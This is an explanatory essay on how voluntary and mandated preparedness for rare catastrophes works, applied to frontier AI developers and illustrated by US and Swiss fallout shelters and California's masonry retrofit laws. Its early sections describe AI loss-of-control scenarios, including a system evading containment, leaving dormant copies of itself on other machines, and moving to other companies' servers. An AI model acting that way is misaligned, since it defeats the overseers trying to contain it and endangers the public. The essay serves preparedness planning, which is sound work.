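# Voluntary and Mandated Preparedness for Rare Catastrophic Incidents in AI Companies

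## What preparedness means and why organisations do too little of it

Preparedness is the work an organisation does before an incident so that its people can detect, contain, report and recover from it. It consists of plans, people, equipment and practice. For example, a hospital might keep a generator and rehearse for a night with hundreds of casualties, and a chemical plant might agree an evacuation route with the local fire brigade.

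AI companies face a version of the same task. The worst incidents they might cause are unlikely in any given year but would do great harm if they happened. Examples include an AI system escaping its developer's control and someone using a stolen model to develop a weapon. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments can urge, pay or require these companies to prepare, and other industries have decades of experience with all three approaches.

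### What a prepared AI company would have in place

RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) in July. The report defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. It finds gaps in detection, escalation and containment.

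Detection depends mostly on tests that developers run before release and on monitoring afterwards. Outsiders do little checking, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Staff also need to know which signs should worry them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of five warning levels. At level 0, nobody has seen any sign of trouble. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled evaluations, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point the same way. A scale like this lets staff decide what counts as alarming before fatigue, fear or an approaching product launch can affect their judgement.

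Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in the industry's safety frameworks. These frameworks are the documents in which developers set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Somani and colleagues ask developers to write escalation protocols. To be useful, such a protocol has to name a person on duty who will respond to an alarm and may halt a training run or withdraw a product without first asking the people whose deadlines depend on it. Whether that person would dare to do so depends on safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals.

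Containment means stopping the incident from spreading. According to RAND, firewalls and malware detection are necessary but may not be enough, and containment may fail altogether if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices, so speed matters a great deal. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates circuit-breakers, which engineers install in advance and which trip automatically, from escalating measures that people authorise step by step against a system that is working to evade them. The mildest measures on the paper's scale are automated kill switches, isolated computing environments and points at which a human must approve the next action, all of which a company can build. The most extreme is shutting down power grids, which only a state could order.

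Reporting alerts outsiders who can help or who are in danger. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes that a developer's loss of control should trigger escalation immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, because the time to intervene is short and no single party can see the whole course of events.

Rehearsal is the element of preparedness that organisations can most easily skip without anyone noticing. An exercise is a rehearsal of an emergency, ranging from a discussion around a table to a full-scale drill. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the smaller kind, in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time in Germany, the Netherlands and France played Cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis. A written plan that nobody has ever exercised is a paper plan,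 and even the people who wrote it don't know whether it would work.

Recovery comes last and involves more than restarting systems. Gruetzemacher puts removing the threat before it, because relaxing containment while the cause is still present restores the conditions in which the incident began. A hostile AI system, for example, might have left dormant copies of itself on other machines.

Preparedness lowers the harm from an incident once it has begun, whereas prevention lowers the chance of one. Some measures, such as an isolated test environment, do both. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024), which is about what the US federal government should do, uses the term more broadly, for efforts to "predict, detect, or prevent" AI emergencies. The narrower sense is more useful for judging companies, since a company can be very good at prevention and still have no idea what to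 do when prevention fails.

### Kinds of pressure, from weak to strong

Organisations prepare under different degrees of outside pressure. The table puts them in rough order of strength.

| Pressure | What the organisation faces |
|---|---|
| Notification | Somebody tells the organisation that it is at risk. |
| Exhortation | Somebody urges or advises it to prepare, with no duty, money or penalty attached. |
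| Voluntary commitment | It promises in public to take stated steps, which no law obliges it to do. |
| Funding and training | Somebody pays for the preparation or teaches staff how to do it. |
| Mandate | The law requires it to prepare. |
| Enforced mandate | The law requires it to prepare, inspectors check, and neglect costs more than compliance. |

The order is approximate because the kinds overlap. Self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules and applies them to its own members, starts out as voluntary commitments but can constrain companies more if the industry body is willing to expel members. An unfunded mandate, a legal duty with no money provided to carry it out, may achieve less than a grant with no duty attached.

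Safety regulations do not ensure that firms comply. *Managing Catastrophic Risk* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2012) points out that chemical firms, especially smaller ones, have little financial reason to follow safety regulations if they expect no inspection or know that the fine will be low, so they may choose to risk being caught. It also estimates that proper enforcement of Florida's existing building codes could have prevented over a third of the damage Hurricane Andrew caused in the state in 1992.

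### Treating small probabilities as zero

Howard Kunreuther, of the Wharton School, spent much of his career studying why people fail to protect themselves against rare disasters. Under the textbook rule, a protective measure is worth buying if its cost *C* is less than the sum of *pB*/(1 + *r*)^*t* over the years *t* = 1 to *T*, where *p* is the yearly probability of the disaster, *B* is the harm the measure would avert if the disaster happened, *r* is the yearly discount rate and *T* is the number of years the measure lasts.

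People seldom reason this way. In *Ignoring Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2001) collect evidence that people hardly consider *p*. In one experiment on risky managerial decisions, only 22 per cent of subjects asked for information about probabilities. In another, people rated a fictitious New Jersey chemical plant about equally safe whether the chance of a death was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. In a third, a laboratory experiment, many subjects bid nothing for insurance, as if the loss could not happen. Insurance is mainly meant for unlikely large losses, but in the laboratory studies in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more cover against likely small ones.

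One explanation is that people use a threshold. If an event's probability seems to fall below some level of concern, they stop considering it, however large the event would be. This can be reasonable, since nobody can investigate every conceivable disaster. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, propose that the time and effort needed to find out the true probability of a rare event can create the threshold. If so, giving people the information ought to help, which is the best argument for notification and exhortation.

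Most of this evidence comes from individuals. Companies have risk departments, but the evidence that they prepare better is mixed. Insurers, who specialise in risk, kept covering terrorism in most American commercial policies after the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center, without charging for it. After September 2001 they and their reinsurers paid more than $35 billion in claims. *Firms' Management of Infrequent Shocks* (Collier, Haughwout and colleagues, 2020) examines businesses around New York after Hurricane Sandy. Of the firms the storm harmed, 38 per cent took on debt because of it and only 15 per cent received insurance payments. Young and small firms had the most trouble borrowing afterwards and had been the least likely to insure beforehand. A shortage of cash may explain their lower rate of insurance just as well as neglect does.

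A post on the blog Overcoming Bias, by contrast, favours shifting responsibility for catastrophic risks from individuals to firms, on the ground that people lose their jobs over big losses but keep them after small ones. Wharton's *Mastering Catastrophic Risk Overview* (2023) lists the 2001 attacks, Hurricane Katrina, the financial crisis and the 2011 Japanese earthquake as events that led many firms to strengthen their risk management. Companies can therefore learn, but these did so only after a catastrophe. *Organizational Decision Making Under Uncertainty Shocks* (Ballesteros and Kunreuther, 2018) adds that such events differ so much that experience of one is hard to use in preparing for the next. Frontier developers had almost no such experience until the agent incidents of 2026.

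Short time horizons further reduce investment in preparedness. Suppose a containment system costs $10m and averts $2m of expected harm a year for ten years. The total benefit is $20m before discounting, so a manager who counts all ten years buys the system. A manager who expects to change jobs in two years counts only $4m of benefit and does not buy it. Kunreuther and Heal call this behaviour among politicians "Not in My Term of Office".

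### When most of the harm falls on others

A company with none of these failings may still decline to prepare, because it can make commercial sense not to when other people would bear most of the harm. Economists call such harm an externality. In August 2003, a failure at an Ohio utility blacked out much of the north-eastern United States and south-eastern Canada and imposed losses on other utilities and their customers.

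The gap can be large. Suppose an AI company is considering a drill programme that costs $5m a year and would cut the harm of a severe incident by 30 per cent. The incident has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year and would do $2bn of harm, of which the company would bear $200m.

| | Harm if the incident happens | Harm the programme averts | Expected value per year | Value less the $5m cost |
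|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the company | $200m | $60m | $0.6m | –$4.4m |
| To society as a whole | $2,000m | $600m | $6m | +$1m |

The programme benefits society but leaves the company worse off. This is true even though nobody in the example is biased and the company has estimated the probability exactly right.

The same figures show how strong each kind of pressure would have to be. Urging might persuade a company that had treated the risk as zero to accept the true figure of 1 per cent. That would raise the programme's value to the company from nothing to $0.6m, still far below its $5m cost. A voluntary commitment can work only by adding an incentive that is not in the table, such as the embarrassment of breaking a public promise, and avoiding that embarrassment would have to be worth $4.4m a year to the company. A subsidy of that amount would also work. So would a mandate backed by fines,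 but if inspectors catch a company that neglects its drills only one year in ten, the fine must exceed $44m. Liability could work too if the company bore about $1.7bn of the $2bn harm, although a company cannot pay more than it has.

Society's gain is small, and it depends on the assumption that drills cut the harm by 30 per cent. If they cut it by only 20 per cent, they avert $4m of harm a year but cost $5m, so they are not worth running. A paper plan that fails in a real incident averts no harm. The 1 per cent probability is also uncertain, because there is no long record of severe AI incidents from which to calculate it.

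### When one firm's effort depends on its neighbours

In 1988 terrorists checked a bag containing a bomb with an airline in Malta that had minimal security. The bag was transferred to a Pan Am feeder flight at Frankfurt and then to Pan Am flight 103 at Heathrow. Staff at both airports assumed it had been inspected in Malta, so nobody inspected it. Better screening of Pan Am's own passengers would not have found the bomb.

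Kunreuther and Heal (2003) developed a theory of cases like this one in *Interdependent Security*. They showed that when firms are alike, a wide range of costs and risks leaves only two stable outcomes: either every firm invests in protection or none does.

Suppose two firms each have a 20 per cent chance of causing an accident that would close down the whole industry and cost each of them $1bn. A second accident would add no further loss, because the industry would already be closed. Protection eliminates a firm's own risk of causing an accident. If the other firm has protected itself, protection is worth 20 per cent of $1bn, or $200m. If the other firm has not, there is a 20 per cent chance that it will close the industry anyway, so protection is worth only 80 per cent as much, or $160m. If protection costs $180m, each firm will therefore protect itself only if the other does. The incentive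 shrinks further as the number of unprotected firms grows. With ten other unprotected firms, protection is worth about $21m.

These probabilities are deliberately high. With a 1 per cent chance of accident per firm, ten careless neighbours reduce the value of protection by only about a tenth. At least in this simple model, the mechanism is therefore weaker than the plain externality when incidents are rare and there are only a handful of frontier developers. It matters more where a threat can move easily between firms, as the bag did. One developer's containment does little good if a runaway system can move to another company's badly guarded servers.

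When risks are interdependent, the rest of an industry may find it worthwhile to take precautions if a few important firms do so first. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that, before 2001, the airlines' trade association could have required screening of all bags, with members refusing transfers from any airline that did not comply. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* describes their wider remedy as a mix of regulation, insurance and third-party inspection, and notes that once every airline checks its baggage thoroughly, none has a reason to stop. With a pure externality, firms need a continuing outside incentive. In the drill example, if the subsidy or the inspector were removed, the company's best course would be to cancel the drills.

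### Three questions to ask of any attempt

**Did organisations act?** The measure is uptake, the share of organisations that took the step asked of them. Calculating it requires knowing how many organisations did not act, but promoters of a scheme tend to publish only a list of those that did.

A real emergency gives the best evidence of whether a plan works. An exercise gives the next best, if the organisers made it hard enough that the plan could fail. Widespread adoption of untested written plans can look like success for years.

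**Would they have acted anyway?** This is the hardest question to answer. Suppose that 20 of 100 factories join a voluntary safety scheme, and that those 20 have half as many accidents per factory as the rest. The scheme may have made them safer, or the safest factories may have joined because they had to change nothing to do so. Organisations that volunteer may already differ from those that do not, a problem called self-selection, so comparing the two groups can mislead. Records of the same factories before and after they joined would help, as would comparing similar towns under different rules.

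The effect of mandates is also hard to isolate, because legislators tend to pass them after disasters, when frightened organisations might have acted anyway. Kunreuther and Pauly give an example from American home insurance. In the 1930s insurers introduced a policy that extended standard fire cover to several other perils. Few people bought it, and some considered it a luxury. In 1938 New England was struck by its first hurricane in a century. Many owners then wanted the cover, and many banks began to require it for a mortgage. It later became part of the standard homeowner's policy. Because owners became frightened at the same time as banks began requiring the cover, sales alone cannot show how much each contributed.

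## Fallout shelters in the United States and Switzerland

A fallout shelter is a room with walls and a roof thick enough to protect people from the radioactive dust from a nuclear explosion. It offers little protection from the blast and fire near the explosion, but it may save people farther away if they can stay inside for about two weeks. In the early 1960s the American government urged households to build shelters at their own expense, while Switzerland required them in new buildings. The two policies allow a rough comparison between voluntary and mandated preparedness.

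### The American campaign

The Eisenhower administration began promoting home shelters in 1958 but left families to pay for them. Its civil defence office worked with trade associations for concrete, timber and asbestos cement on standard designs, which it advertised through pamphlets, posters and exhibitions (Bishop, 2019, *The Struggle to Sell Survival*). When John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961, the country had only about 1,500 home shelters, according to American Heritage's *When Bunkers Last In The Backyard Bloom'd*.

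A House subcommittee chaired by Chet Holifield, a California congressman, had investigated the policy in 1960. *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe, 1981), a history of civil defence written for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, recounts the subcommittee's findings. The subcommittee surveyed state governors and the mayors of the largest cities, and their answers were mostly discouraging. It reported that films, lectures and bulletins could not shield anyone from radiation, and concluded that there would be no national shelter programme unless the federal government paid for communal shelters and directed their construction. Holifield had held much the same view before the hearings began, but the small number of shelters supported it.

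Kennedy nevertheless urged Americans again to prepare, much more forcefully than before. On 25 July 1961, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over access to West Berlin, he told a television audience of 50 million that he hoped to let every citizen know how to protect their family from attack. Officials then distributed 22 million copies of a manual called *The Family Fallout Shelter*. The Federal Housing Administration began insuring loans for shelters costing up to $10,000. The insurance repaid lenders if borrowers defaulted, so households that borrowed still had to pay the full cost of a shelter, which was around $2,000 for a prefabricated one. In October, Kennedy directly called on Americans to build shelters.

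### How many households built one

Very few people built home shelters. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago and had received 260,000 copies of the manual, only 19 people had applied for a permit to build one by 19 November 1961. American Heritage reports that only 3,500 people nationwide asked for a shelter loan in the first year. An estimated 600 shelter companies went bankrupt.

Surveys produced higher figures. *Some Public Views on Civil Defense Programs* (Nehnevajsa, Brodie and colleagues, 1964) reports that 2.2 per cent of a national probability sample of 1,434 people said in the summer of 1963 that their family had set up a fallout shelter. A Columbia University survey in the same year found 2 per cent nationally, and a Michigan State University study found 1.4 per cent in eight large cities in 1961.

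Two per cent of American households would have been about a million, roughly 300 times the number of loan requests. Some owners no doubt paid in cash and never told the building inspector. But much of the gap probably arose because people used the word "shelter" loosely. *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue* (Levine and Modell, 1964) reports on 1,828 interviews that Columbia commissioned in nine north-eastern communities in early 1963. The interviewers visited 76 homes whose owners said they had a shelter. Some owners had only chosen a part of the house to hide in, and a quarter of the shelters had cost less than $100. Only half met the government's structural specifications. Thirteen had ventilators and eight had radiation detectors.

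The researchers found these homes in building inspectors' files, so their sample probably overrepresented serious builders. If only half of even these shelters were sound, probably fewer than 1 per cent of American households had an adequate shelter.

The owners were mostly well-off, well-educated people who lived in their own detached houses and were active in local affairs. They were also more likely than their neighbours to see armed force as a legitimate tool of national policy. The national sample shows the same pattern for income and home ownership, but it contained only 31 shelter owners. For example, its finding that people with combat experience were twice as likely to have a shelter as other veterans is based on about eight owners in one group and seven in the other.

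### Why the others did not

Cost was the most common obstacle. About one person in five in the nine communities had thought seriously about building a shelter. Most of those who still meant to build said they had not done so because of the expense. Those who had given up the idea mentioned expense and the easing of world tension about equally often. Only a third of the large majority who had never considered building said they opposed the programme. The rest lacked money, property or space, or saw no immediate danger. Over half of all respondents said they would definitely or probably build a shelter if they had the room or the money, though saying so did not commit them to building one.

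Many people also doubted that shelters would work. Some questioned whether the structures were strong enough, and others dreaded what they would find when they came out. In November 1961 Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, argued that the Soviet Union could explode its bombs high above cities, producing little fallout but starting enormous fires that would turn suburban shelters into ovens. Even so, 71 per cent of the townspeople thought that people in their neighbourhood would have at least an even chance of surviving an attack in shelters, while 35 per cent thought so without them. Doubt that shelters would work therefore cannot explain most of the inaction.

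The moral objection got more attention in the newspapers. A hardware dealer in Austin, Texas, told reporters that he had equipped his shelter with rifles to keep the neighbours out. A Jesuit priest defended the use of force at the shelter door, and clergymen across the country condemned him. American Heritage treats this quarrel as the turning point and reports that almost all shelter contractors' customers insisted on secrecy. Levine and Modell found little sign of such shame. Three in four builders said their neighbours knew about the shelter, and nearly all the neighbours were indifferent to it. The survey took place more than a year after the quarrel, and feelings may have cooled by then. These findings also come from people who had built shelters, so they leave out anyone the clergy's criticism had deterred. Still, few respondents raised the moral objection, so it is unlikely to have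 stopped most Americans from building.

Bishop puts more weight on distrust of the sellers. The government had asked families to buy shelters whose quality they could not judge, and they had good reason to suspect the people selling them. The number of officially approved regional dealers rose from 51 to 351 in the second half of 1961, while thousands of other firms set up without approval. One Las Vegas company turned a swimming-pool design upside down and sold it as a shelter. The House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* (September 1961) opened by warning the public about fly-by-night builders.

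Better information does not seem to have increased support for shelters, as we would expect it to if people neglect rare disasters because they lack facts. In the nine communities, people who knew more about nuclear matters were less likely to favour shelters. Education and income may explain part of this, because richer and better-educated people were more sceptical in general. Among these sceptics, those who had read a government pamphlet were more favourable than those who had not, but people already interested in shelters were also more likely to pick up the pamphlet.

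Perceived local danger also made little difference to support for the shelter programme. In Chicopee, Massachusetts, next to a bomber base, 80 per cent of householders thought their town was in certain or great danger of being a target, compared with only 16 per cent in Port Jervis, New York. Yet support was strongest in Port Jervis.

### From back gardens to existing buildings

Levine and Modell write that the government had virtually abandoned the home programme as a failure within half a year. In May 1961, two months before the Berlin speech, Kennedy had already asked Congress to fund its replacement, a search for shelter space in existing buildings. The new programme began in September, while officials were still urging families to build their own shelters, so households had some reason to wait. Most of the respondents in 1963 seem to have regarded shelter as the government's job, and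 three in four wanted public shelters in their community if the federal or state government paid.

Existing buildings also had practical advantages. Large ones gave better protection at lower cost than shelters dug in backyards, and they could take in tenants and the poor, whom the campaign for home shelters had left out. Engineers surveyed the buildings, owners signed agreements to let the public in, and the government supplied signs, food, water containers and medical kits. Owners received no payment but had to do very little.

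By mid-1967 the survey had found space for 160.2 million people. Owners had licensed space for 98.7 million of them, and officials had stocked enough supplies to keep 47.1 million people for 14 days. Yoshpe calls this progress truly impressive, but some of it came from relaxing the standard after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The programme had originally required shelters to cut radiation to a hundredth of the level outside. It then accepted a fortieth, which more than doubled the available space. Much of that space was in city centres, where people worked but did not sleep.

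To fill the gaps, the administration proposed to pay schools, hospitals and other non-profit institutions $25 for each new shelter place, up to about two-thirds of the cost. It expected the subsidy to produce around 100 million places in five years. Congress never passed the necessary law, so it is unknown whether institutions would have taken the money. Yoshpe concludes that after three decades the United States still had only a marginal civil defence programme, chiefly because presidents and Congress neglected it. He favours a stronger programme and says less about whether neglect may have been a reasonable choice.

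Local governments provide some evidence of how organisations, as opposed to families, responded. By mid-1967 state and local governments had set up 2,858 protected emergency operating centres, from which officials could direct a response. Federal money had helped to pay for only 969 of them, which suggests that some organisations will prepare without a grant. Yet the country had more than 20,000 counties and incorporated local governments, so at most about one in seven had set up a centre.

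### The Swiss duty to build

Swiss voters approved a constitutional article on civil defence in 1959. Legislation in 1963 generally required anyone putting up a new building with a basement to include a shelter. Authorities could check the plans before allowing construction, which made the requirement hard to evade. Federal, cantonal and local governments at first paid part of the extra cost, but private owners later had to pay it all. Owners who were excused from building a shelter had to pay towards public shelters instead.

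By the early 2020s Switzerland had roughly 370,000 shelters with about nine million places, slightly more than one for each resident. But some cantons, including Geneva, have too few places for their population.

The duty still exists in a weaker form. Since 2012 it has applied mainly to residential buildings with at least 38 rooms, in municipalities that are short of shelter places. Builders of smaller buildings normally pay instead, at a rate the cantons have set at between 400 and 800 francs per place. In 2024 the government proposed raising the rate to 1,400 francs, partly to pay for renovating ageing shelters.

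### How much the comparison can bear

Shelter coverage was about 100 per cent in Switzerland and 2 per cent in the United States, but the legal duty was not the only difference between the two countries. American families were asked to add a shelter to a home they already had, whereas Swiss builders were told to thicken the walls of a basement they were about to dig, and tenants got a place without doing anything. A request that was inexpensive to follow and made at a convenient time might have done better in the United States as well. The Swiss also had decades to replace and extend their buildings, while the American campaign lasted a few months.

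Switzerland's strategic position made shelters more credible there than in the United States. As a small neutral country, it could hope to stay out of a nuclear war and face mainly fallout from attacks on its neighbours. The United States would have been a principal target, and American critics of civil defence argued that shelters would only encourage the Soviet Union to build more missiles.

Countries also self-select, because a mandate needs political consent and the people who grant it may already be unusually willing to prepare. Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, proposed compulsory shelters for his state around 1960, and the legislature turned him down. The Swiss result shows what a mandate can achieve where voters accept it and officials check building plans, but Americans might not have tolerated one.

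Households also differ from companies in their incentive and ability to prepare. A family that builds no shelter risks its own life, so its inaction cannot be explained by the harm falling on strangers. A company often lacks that incentive to prepare, but it usually has more money than a family and specialist staff to judge what it is buying.

High uptake does not prove that the shelters would have worked, because no nuclear attack has tested them and exercises have covered only parts of the system. The most ambitious exercise took place in Lucerne in 1987, when civil defence workers tried to turn the Sonnenberg motorway tunnel into a shelter for 20,000 people. They had serious difficulties, including a blast door that would not close properly, and the authorities later cut the shelter's capacity to about 2,000.

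Nobody had the figures needed to judge whether shelters were worth their cost. Experts told Congress in 1959 that moderate protection for 200 million Americans would cost between $5bn and $20bn and could reduce deaths in an assumed attack from about 25 per cent of the population to 3 per cent, saving 44 million lives. If such an attack had a 1 per cent chance of happening while the shelters lasted, they would save an expected 440,000 lives, at a cost of up to about $45,000 each. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the cost would be up to about $4.5m per life. Both estimates assume that people would reach the shelters in time and that the enemy would not change its plan of attack in response to the shelters.

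## Brick buildings in California's earthquake zones

California allows a closer comparison than the one between Switzerland and the United States. Starting in 1986, its cities and counties put different degrees of pressure on owners of the same kind of building, and a state agency counted the results.

The buildings have walls of unreinforced masonry, mostly brick with no steel inside, and generally date from before the mid-1930s. In an earthquake, their parapets and walls can fall into the street, and their floors and roofs may collapse because the builders never tied them firmly to the walls. Owners can reduce the danger with a retrofit, for example by bracing the parapets and anchoring the walls. An estimate from the 1980s put the cost of retrofitting some 25,000 buildings at about $4bn, or roughly $160,000 each. The owner pays for the retrofit, but many of the people at risk are tenants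 and passers-by.

### A law that left the choice to cities

The 1986 law applied to 365 local governments in the zone closest to active faults, where more than three-quarters of Californians lived. By 1 January 1990, each had to list its unreinforced masonry buildings, adopt a programme to reduce their risk, and report to the state's Seismic Safety Commission. The law recommended that local governments order owners to strengthen the buildings, but a programme only had to notify owners that buildings of this type had performed badly in past earthquakes. Neither the state nor the cities had to pay for any of the work, and the state exempted its own buildings.

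The California Seismic Safety Commission's *Status of the Unreinforced Masonry Building Law* (2006) describes the programmes that cities and counties chose. Mandatory programmes required owners to strengthen their buildings or otherwise reduce the risk by a deadline. Voluntary programmes set a standard for retrofits and required owners to assess their buildings and state in a public letter when they intended to do the work, but did not require the work itself. Under notification-only programmes, the city wrote to owners and took no further action. Some cities devised their own variations.

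Many local governments missed the deadline, which fell about eleven weeks after the Loma Prieta earthquake of October 1989. The earthquake killed 62 people, at least ten of them because of unreinforced masonry. The Los Angeles Times' *Quake Panel Prods Cities on Masonry Peril* reported that only a quarter of the local governments had listed their buildings and started a programme. Another fifth said they had no such buildings, and forty-nine had told the Commission nothing. The law carried no penalties, and the Commission's director, Thomas Tobin, called for legislation to add them and fund the work.

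Most local governments eventually complied. The California Seismic Safety Commission's *Status of the Unreinforced Masonry Building Law* (1995) counted 84 per cent as substantially compliant, including 20 per cent that had no unreinforced masonry buildings. By 2006 the figure was about 94 per cent, although the law still set no fine for cities that ignored it. The earthquake may have frightened some councils into acting, and the Commission's published reports on each city may have embarrassed others. Complying also took little effort, since a city could satisfy the law by sending letters.

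### What happened to the buildings

By 2006 most programmes had been running for about 16 years. The Commission's counts show large differences between them.

| Programme | Local governments | Buildings | Retrofitted | Demolished | Retrofitted or demolished | Buildings left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 134 | 19,043 | 70% | 17% | 87% | 2,480 |
| Voluntary | 39 | 1,269 | 16% | 8% | 24% | 963 |
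| Notification only | 46 | 1,487 | 7% | 6% | 13% | 1,298 |
| Other | 41 | 3,737 | 15% | 11% | 26% | 2,776 |
| No programme | 23 | 409 | 4% | 27% | 31% | 284 |
| All | 283 | 25,945 | 55% | 15% | 70% | 7,801 |

Demolition accounts for most of the 31 per cent in places with no programme, which is why they seem to have done better than places that wrote to owners. Owners in places with no programme tore down 110 of the 409 buildings and retrofitted only 15. People demolish old buildings for many reasons besides safety. In Big Bear Lake, for instance, nine came down after a 1992 earthquake had damaged them. If we count only retrofits, places that notified owners did slightly better than places with no programme, at 7 per cent against 4 per cent. In Kern County, which notified the owners of 141 buildings, one building met the retrofit standard.

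A city complied with the state law by adopting a programme, whether or not any owner acted on it, so 98 per cent of the buildings could be in a programme while 30 per cent remained untouched. Of the 7,801 untouched buildings, 7,517 stood in places that had complied. The voluntary, notification-only and other programmes covered a quarter of all the buildings but nearly two-thirds of the untouched ones. If owners in those places had acted at the same rate as owners under mandates, they would have dealt with about 4,200 more buildings. That assumes the type of programme caused the whole difference, which is doubtful.

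### Incentives and warning signs

Eight cities with voluntary programmes offered owners financial incentives. Owners there retrofitted an average of 20 per cent of the buildings, compared with 14 per cent in the 31 places without incentives. The California Seismic Safety Commission concluded that incentives seem to encourage retrofits, though more slowly than orders do. But with only eight cities in the first group, one or two unusual ones could account for the difference. The Commission thought the incentives were usually too small to make the work attractive to owners, who also had difficulty borrowing for it.

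Warning signs provided a small test of adding a penalty to an existing duty. State law required owners to post a sign at the entrance of an unreinforced masonry building, but until 2004 no one could enforce the rule. In a survey that year, local governments reported 276 signs, on about 1 per cent of the buildings. New legislation allowed fines of $250 and then $1,000, and let any member of the public sue if officials failed to act. By 2006 the number of signs had risen to 758. A higher survey response rate may explain some of the increase, but that rate rose only from 39 to 47 per cent, while the number of signs nearly tripled.

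Even so, 758 signs would cover only about a tenth of the untouched buildings. Local officials had discretion over fines, and Redwood City told the Commission that enforcing the rule was not its responsibility. A sign is also of limited use to people who have to enter the building. In 1990, David Gardner, the president of the University of California, raised this objection to a proposal for signs on unsafe campus buildings, asking, "What is a student to do?" The buildings included the main libraries at Berkeley and Los Angeles.

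### How much the type of programme explains

Cities chose their own programmes, so self-selection could account for part of the gap between 87 and 24 per cent, most likely through the property market. Where rents are high, owners can recover the cost of a retrofit, and a council can order one without forcing many shops to close. Where shops already stand vacant, the council may prefer to send owners a letter. Owners in the high-rent city would probably have done more work than owners in the other city even if neither council had ordered it.

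Los Angeles also complicates the comparison, because it had 9,211 of the 19,043 buildings in the mandatory group. Its ordinance dates from 1981 and Long Beach's from 1971. Both came before the state law, which therefore cannot explain the strictest rules in either city. But the result does not depend on Los Angeles, since the rate for the remaining mandatory places is still about 86 per cent. The 1995 report lists only ten pioneering cities, so most of the 134 mandatory programmes must have come after the state law, which had only recommended them.

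Mandatory and voluntary programmes can also be compared within Los Angeles. The city ordered the owners of 8,079 buildings with load-bearing brick walls to strengthen or demolish them, and by 2006 they had done so for all but four. For another 1,132 buildings, in which brick only fills the gaps in a frame, the city sent notices from 1993 and published guidelines for voluntary work. Owners retrofitted 11 of those. Both groups had the same local economy and building department, so neither can explain the difference. But the second group had 12 fewer years in which to act, and California had no uniform retrofit code for such buildings, which left their owners with less guidance. Those disadvantages may have reduced the number of retrofits, but they are unlikely to explain a rate as low as 1 per cent.

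Some cities also changed category. San Bernardino ordered retrofits in 1993, postponed the deadlines by three years in 1996, and by 2006 required the work only when a building had stood vacant. By then, owners had retrofitted 14 of 170 buildings and demolished 55. The Commission now describes the city as formerly mandatory, so its poor record is probably excluded from the results for mandates, which would make the 87 per cent somewhat too high.

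The data also have gaps, since only 134 of the 283 local governments with such buildings answered the 2006 survey. Another 51 had already dealt with all their buildings, and for the remaining 98 the Commission had only older information or none. But the governments that replied had 74 per cent of the buildings, so the statewide totals are more reliable than the figures for individual cities. West Hollywood, for example, had a mandatory programme for 101 buildings but is listed with a rate of zero because its entry contains no data.

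How long ago a city ordered the work also matters, because owners tend to wait for a deadline. Five cities that ordered work at different dates had reached very different stages by 2006.

| City | Year of ordinance | Buildings | Retrofitted or demolished by 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Beach | 1971 | 936 | 99% |
| Los Angeles (load-bearing walls) | 1981 | 8,079 | Almost 100% |
| San Francisco | 1992 | 1,985 | 86% |
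| St Helena | 1998 | 33 | 55% |
| San Diego | 2001 | 728 | 23% |

San Francisco gave owners between three and a half and 13 years, depending on the risk, and authorised $350m of bonds to fund loans to them. San Diego's low figure excludes more than 200 buildings on which owners had done part of the work. St Helena is the most informative case, because eight years into its ten-year deadline it had achieved more than twice the average rate of voluntary programmes, most of which had run for 16 years. But it also gave rebates and waived fees, so its result is for an order combined with financial help.

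Voluntary programmes sometimes succeeded. San Carlos and San Juan Capistrano dealt with all their buildings, 12 in one city and 19 in the other, without ordering anyone to act. With so few owners, officials could perhaps talk to each of them. Riverside's voluntary programme dealt with only 22 per cent of its 200 buildings, mostly through demolition.

Cities have since written ordinances for other dangerous buildings. Voluntary ordinances often precede mandatory ones, according to *California Retrofit Ordinances for Concrete Buildings* (2025), a briefing from the engineering firm SGH. San Francisco exempts owners who follow its voluntary standard for concrete buildings from any new mandate for 20 years. These owners may volunteer because they expect a mandate, so even high uptake would not show that a voluntary standard works without the prospect of one.

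### Whether the retrofits saved lives

The California Seismic Safety Commission reported that retrofits in and around Los Angeles greatly reduced economic losses and the threat to life in the 1994 Northridge earthquake. Fillmore, a town that did not require owners to reduce the risk, suffered greater losses. The Commission also found that some retrofits were poorly designed and built, which made the damage worse.

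The evidence is plausible but weak. Shaking varies from one town to the next, and the Commission admitted that nobody had systematically recorded how different kinds of building performed. It described much of the information as anecdotal and therefore probably biased. It had also recommended mandatory programmes for years, so it had a reason to see success in them. A credible estimate of lives saved would have to compare retrofitted and unretrofitted buildings that had similar numbers of people inside and experienced similar shaking. The standards aim to reduce, not eliminate, the risk of death from collapse, and 13 per cent of all the buildings had met only a local standard that differed from the state's model code.

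*Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on wildfires, uses a better method. It compares homes of different ages in places with and without California's wildfire building codes, using records of most American homes that wildfires have reached since 2000. If homes built after a code took effect survive more often than older ones nearby, and places without the code show no such jump, general differences between towns cannot explain the improvement. The paper finds that the codes greatly improved survival and also benefited neighbouring homes. However, the codes apply to new houses, and meeting them during construction is much easier than strengthening an old brick building with tenants in it.

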